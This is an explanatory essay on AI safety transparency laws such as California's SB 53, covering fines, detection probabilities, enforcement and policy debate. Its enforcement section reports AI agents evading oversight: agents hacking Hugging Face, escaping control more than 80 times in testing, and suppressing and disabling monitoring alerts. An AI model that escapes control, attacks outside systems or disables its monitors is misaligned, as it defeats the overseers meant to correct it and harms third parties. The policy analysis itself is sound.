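| $10m (ten violations at $1m each) | 91% | No rate is high enough |
| $100m (100 violations at $1m each) | 50% | 100% |
| $1.2bn (3% of a $40bn turnover) | 7.7% | 8.3% |

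The result depends heavily on how a court counts violations. SB 53 sets its maximum fine "per violation" and ties the amount to severity, but doesn't specify whether a false claim repeated in five documents is one violation or five. A developer that repeated a false claim in its framework, several model reports and a year of confidential summaries might be fined for ten or more violations, but the fines wouldn't match its $100m gain until it had committed 100. Breaking each of the three states' laws once would cost it at most $3m.

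New York and Illinois triple the maximum penalty for later violations, but this has little effect here because a developer whose first lie went unnoticed would still face only the $1m maximum if the state caught its second.

The EU's maximum fine is a share of turnover, so it is much smaller for a small company. A developer with a turnover of $500m would face a maximum of €15m, so the required detection probability would be about 85%. The Commission must also consider how serious an infringement was and how long it lasted, so it may fine a large company much less than 3% of turnover. If developers expected a fine of $120m instead of $1.2bn, the required probability would rise from about 8% to 45%.

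Smaller lies are easier to deter. If regulators discover 20% of false reports and a developer loses its gain when caught, a fine deters lies worth up to a quarter of its amount. A $1m fine deters lies worth up to $250,000, and a $1.2bn fine deters lies worth up to $300m. The state laws may therefore deter late paperwork or missing documents, which save a developer little. The same limit applies to incidents that a developer could hide, because it may lose business by reporting them.

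### What the formula leaves out

Customers can punish a false report much more than the state can. Suppose exposure would cost the developer the $100m it gained and another $300m in sales of its other products. With a $1m fine, the probability of detection needed to deter a lie then falls from 99% to 100/401, or about 25%. Almost all of this deterrence comes from the lost sales, which depend on customers learning about the lie and caring about it. They can't react to a confidential report.

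Honest reports may also cost developers less than in the example, because a transparency rule still lets a developer that admits high risk release its system. Suppose the admission would cost it only $5m in sales, while being caught hiding the risk would cost it the same $5m plus a $1m fine. The developer would then need to expect only about an 83% chance of detection for honesty to be worthwhile. That is still high, and the admission protects nobody unless customers or regulators act on it.

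False public statements also expose a developer to lawsuits under other laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans misleading business practices and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That is far less than SB 53's $1m, but there can be many more violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302m against Johnson & Johnson for misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per communication. At $2,500 each, 40,000 violations would match the $100m gain.

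The state can also ask a court to make a company hand over the profits from an unlawful practice. If the court took the full $100m, the developer would be in the same position as one caught before release. With a $1m penalty, the required detection probability would then be 99%, which is very high but no longer impossible.

SB 53 may therefore deter false statements mainly by putting them on record. A framework that the law requires a developer to publish can later become evidence in a different case. But the Act has an exception for false statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. Legislators added this exception late, according to a California State Assembly analysis. It protects honest mistakes, which are common in a field where tests are unreliable. It also means that finding a false statement is not enough to establish a violation, because the state may have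 to examine what the developer knew when it made the statement.

Employees are often best placed to supply that evidence, but SB 53 offers them no financial reward for doing so. Even if the state paid whistleblowers 30% of the fine, as American financial regulators sometimes do, a whistleblower would receive only $300,000 from a $1m fine, a tenth of what the researcher in the earlier example expected to lose by reporting.

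### The record so far

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have no enforcement record yet. Companies have published the frameworks that SB 53 requires, and Anthropic released its own in December 2025, before the law took effect. OES is due to start publishing annual summaries of incident reports in 2027. These will contain only anonymized, combined information, so the public will learn how many incidents developers reported but not how many they left out.

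In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation of a breach. It said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI disputed this. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute illustrates how hard it is to enforce promises that developers write themselves, since a developer can use unclear wording as a defense.

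An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July exposed a larger gap. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, considers this omission a mistake. While amending the bill, legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

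Another category of reportable incident in SB 53 covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring. According to the state's later complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This counts as a reportable incident only if the agents used deception and their behavior showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgment first, and it has a reason to decide that the incident isn't reportable.

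The EU's Code is broader in this respect because it asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. But the AI Act regulates models on the European market, so it is less clear how far it covers an attack by an unreleased model during a test.

California investigated OpenAI under its general powers instead of waiting for a report. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company at the end of September 2026 and sued it on November 16. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models.

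The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks.

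The figure suggests that an investigation can bring out information that a routine reporting duty doesn't. But according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoena with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to reveal as little as possible, because its answers may increase the penalty.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to work with the Attorney General (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The suit could discourage disclosure if developers conclude that the companies that disclose most are the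 first to be sued, or encourage it if they conclude that California punishes misleading assurances. The effect depends largely on whether the court treats OpenAI's published reports as a reason for leniency.

Four days before the state sued, several nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same general law and asks for court orders, not damages. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalties. Both cases are at an early stage, and the plaintiffs have yet to prove their allegations.

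### The case for starting with transparency

The 2025 California expert report by Bommasani and colleagues is the main argument for laws like SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for it after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have regulated AI safety more directly. The report recommends a "trust but verify" policy. Developers would disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and governments would check this information with help from outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and an incident reporting system.

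Part of the argument for transparency laws is that governments don't yet know enough to write good technical rules. A law requiring particular tests in 2025 might have become outdated within months, whereas a law requiring developers to explain their current practices would still apply as those practices changed. Disclosure also helps a government decide whether it needs stronger powers. In the running example, the best blanket policy depends on the share of systems that are high-risk. A regulator that could estimate this share from reports would know which blanket policy to choose, even if it couldn't identify the high-risk systems.

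The weakness of this argument is that the estimate depends on the reports. If high-risk developers leave out their worst results, the share will look too low, and the government may conclude that it doesn't need stronger powers. Bommasani and colleagues partly address this problem by recommending verification alongside disclosure. SB 53 adopted the disclosure duties, incident reports and some whistleblower protection, but not compulsory outside evaluation. SB 813 adds voluntary outside evaluation, and Illinois is the first state to require audits.

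Transparency can also lead to stronger laws. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen the Act after the Hugging Face attack. A public incident changed the position of the company responsible, or at least the position it was willing to defend. An established company may also support stricter rules for less principled reasons, since it can afford compliance more easily than a new rival.

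### The case that the laws are too weak

Critics said from the start that California had given up too much. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that, after lobbying by the technology industry, legislators weakened the bill by trading away safety and liability provisions and, among other changes, cutting the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m.

That cut made less difference than it seems to, because even a $10m fine would require a detection probability of 91% in the running example, and no probability would be enough if the developer kept its gain. The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes a version of that bill with annual independent audits and penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $500m to train, the maximum penalties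 would have been $50m and $150m, and the required detection probabilities 67% and 40%. Good audits might achieve those probabilities if the state could also stop the deployment.

The narrower definition of an incident may have mattered more than the lower fine, because a larger fine for failing to report has no effect on events that developers don't have to report.

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that a stricter bill might not have become law, as Newsom's veto of SB 1047 showed. They can also reply that general consumer law covers some of what the Act leaves out, and the suit against OpenAI supports this second point to some extent. But the state filed that suit four months after the attack, and a court may take years to decide it. A lawsuit can punish a company for misleading the public, but it usually comes too late to inform a decision about releasing a particular system.

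The legislators who wrote the three state laws don't consider them sufficient. In September 2026 Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on developers to negotiate a joint framework for the pace of development, with independent verification. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they said that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but that such a pact would not replace legislation. The White House accord reached later that month is voluntary, like the pact they proposed.

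### The case that the laws are too burdensome

The technology industry's main complaint is that companies will have to follow a different law in each state. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued in December 2026 that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses and could lead some services to leave certain states. Schruers wants a national standard, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

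This complaint is weaker for safety reporting than for AI law in general. The three state laws apply most of their duties only to developers with more than $500m in revenue, so few small businesses have to comply. New York also amended its law to bring it closer to California's. Where deadlines differ, a developer can usually meet the shortest one everywhere. But a company that reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days may have to describe an incident before it understands it, and a hurried report is more likely to contain mistakes.

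CCIA, Schruers's trade association, has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600bn through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561bn of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is of very little use for judging the cost of safety reports from a few large developers.

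A better objection is that reporting can use up scarce expertise. If a developer's safety team spends its time on documents that nobody checks, the public gets neither useful information nor safer systems. Audits and a dedicated regulator would make the documents more useful, but they would also add to the cost.

Congress may replace part of the state system. As introduced in the House in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has since been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her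 Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

A federal minimum would preserve Illinois's audits if they were stricter than the federal ones, but someone would have to decide which law is stricter. Suppose a state law sets a 72-hour deadline and a $1m fine, while the federal law sets a 15-day deadline and a $100m fine. The state deadline is tougher, but the larger federal fine gives a high-risk developer a much stronger reason to report honestly.
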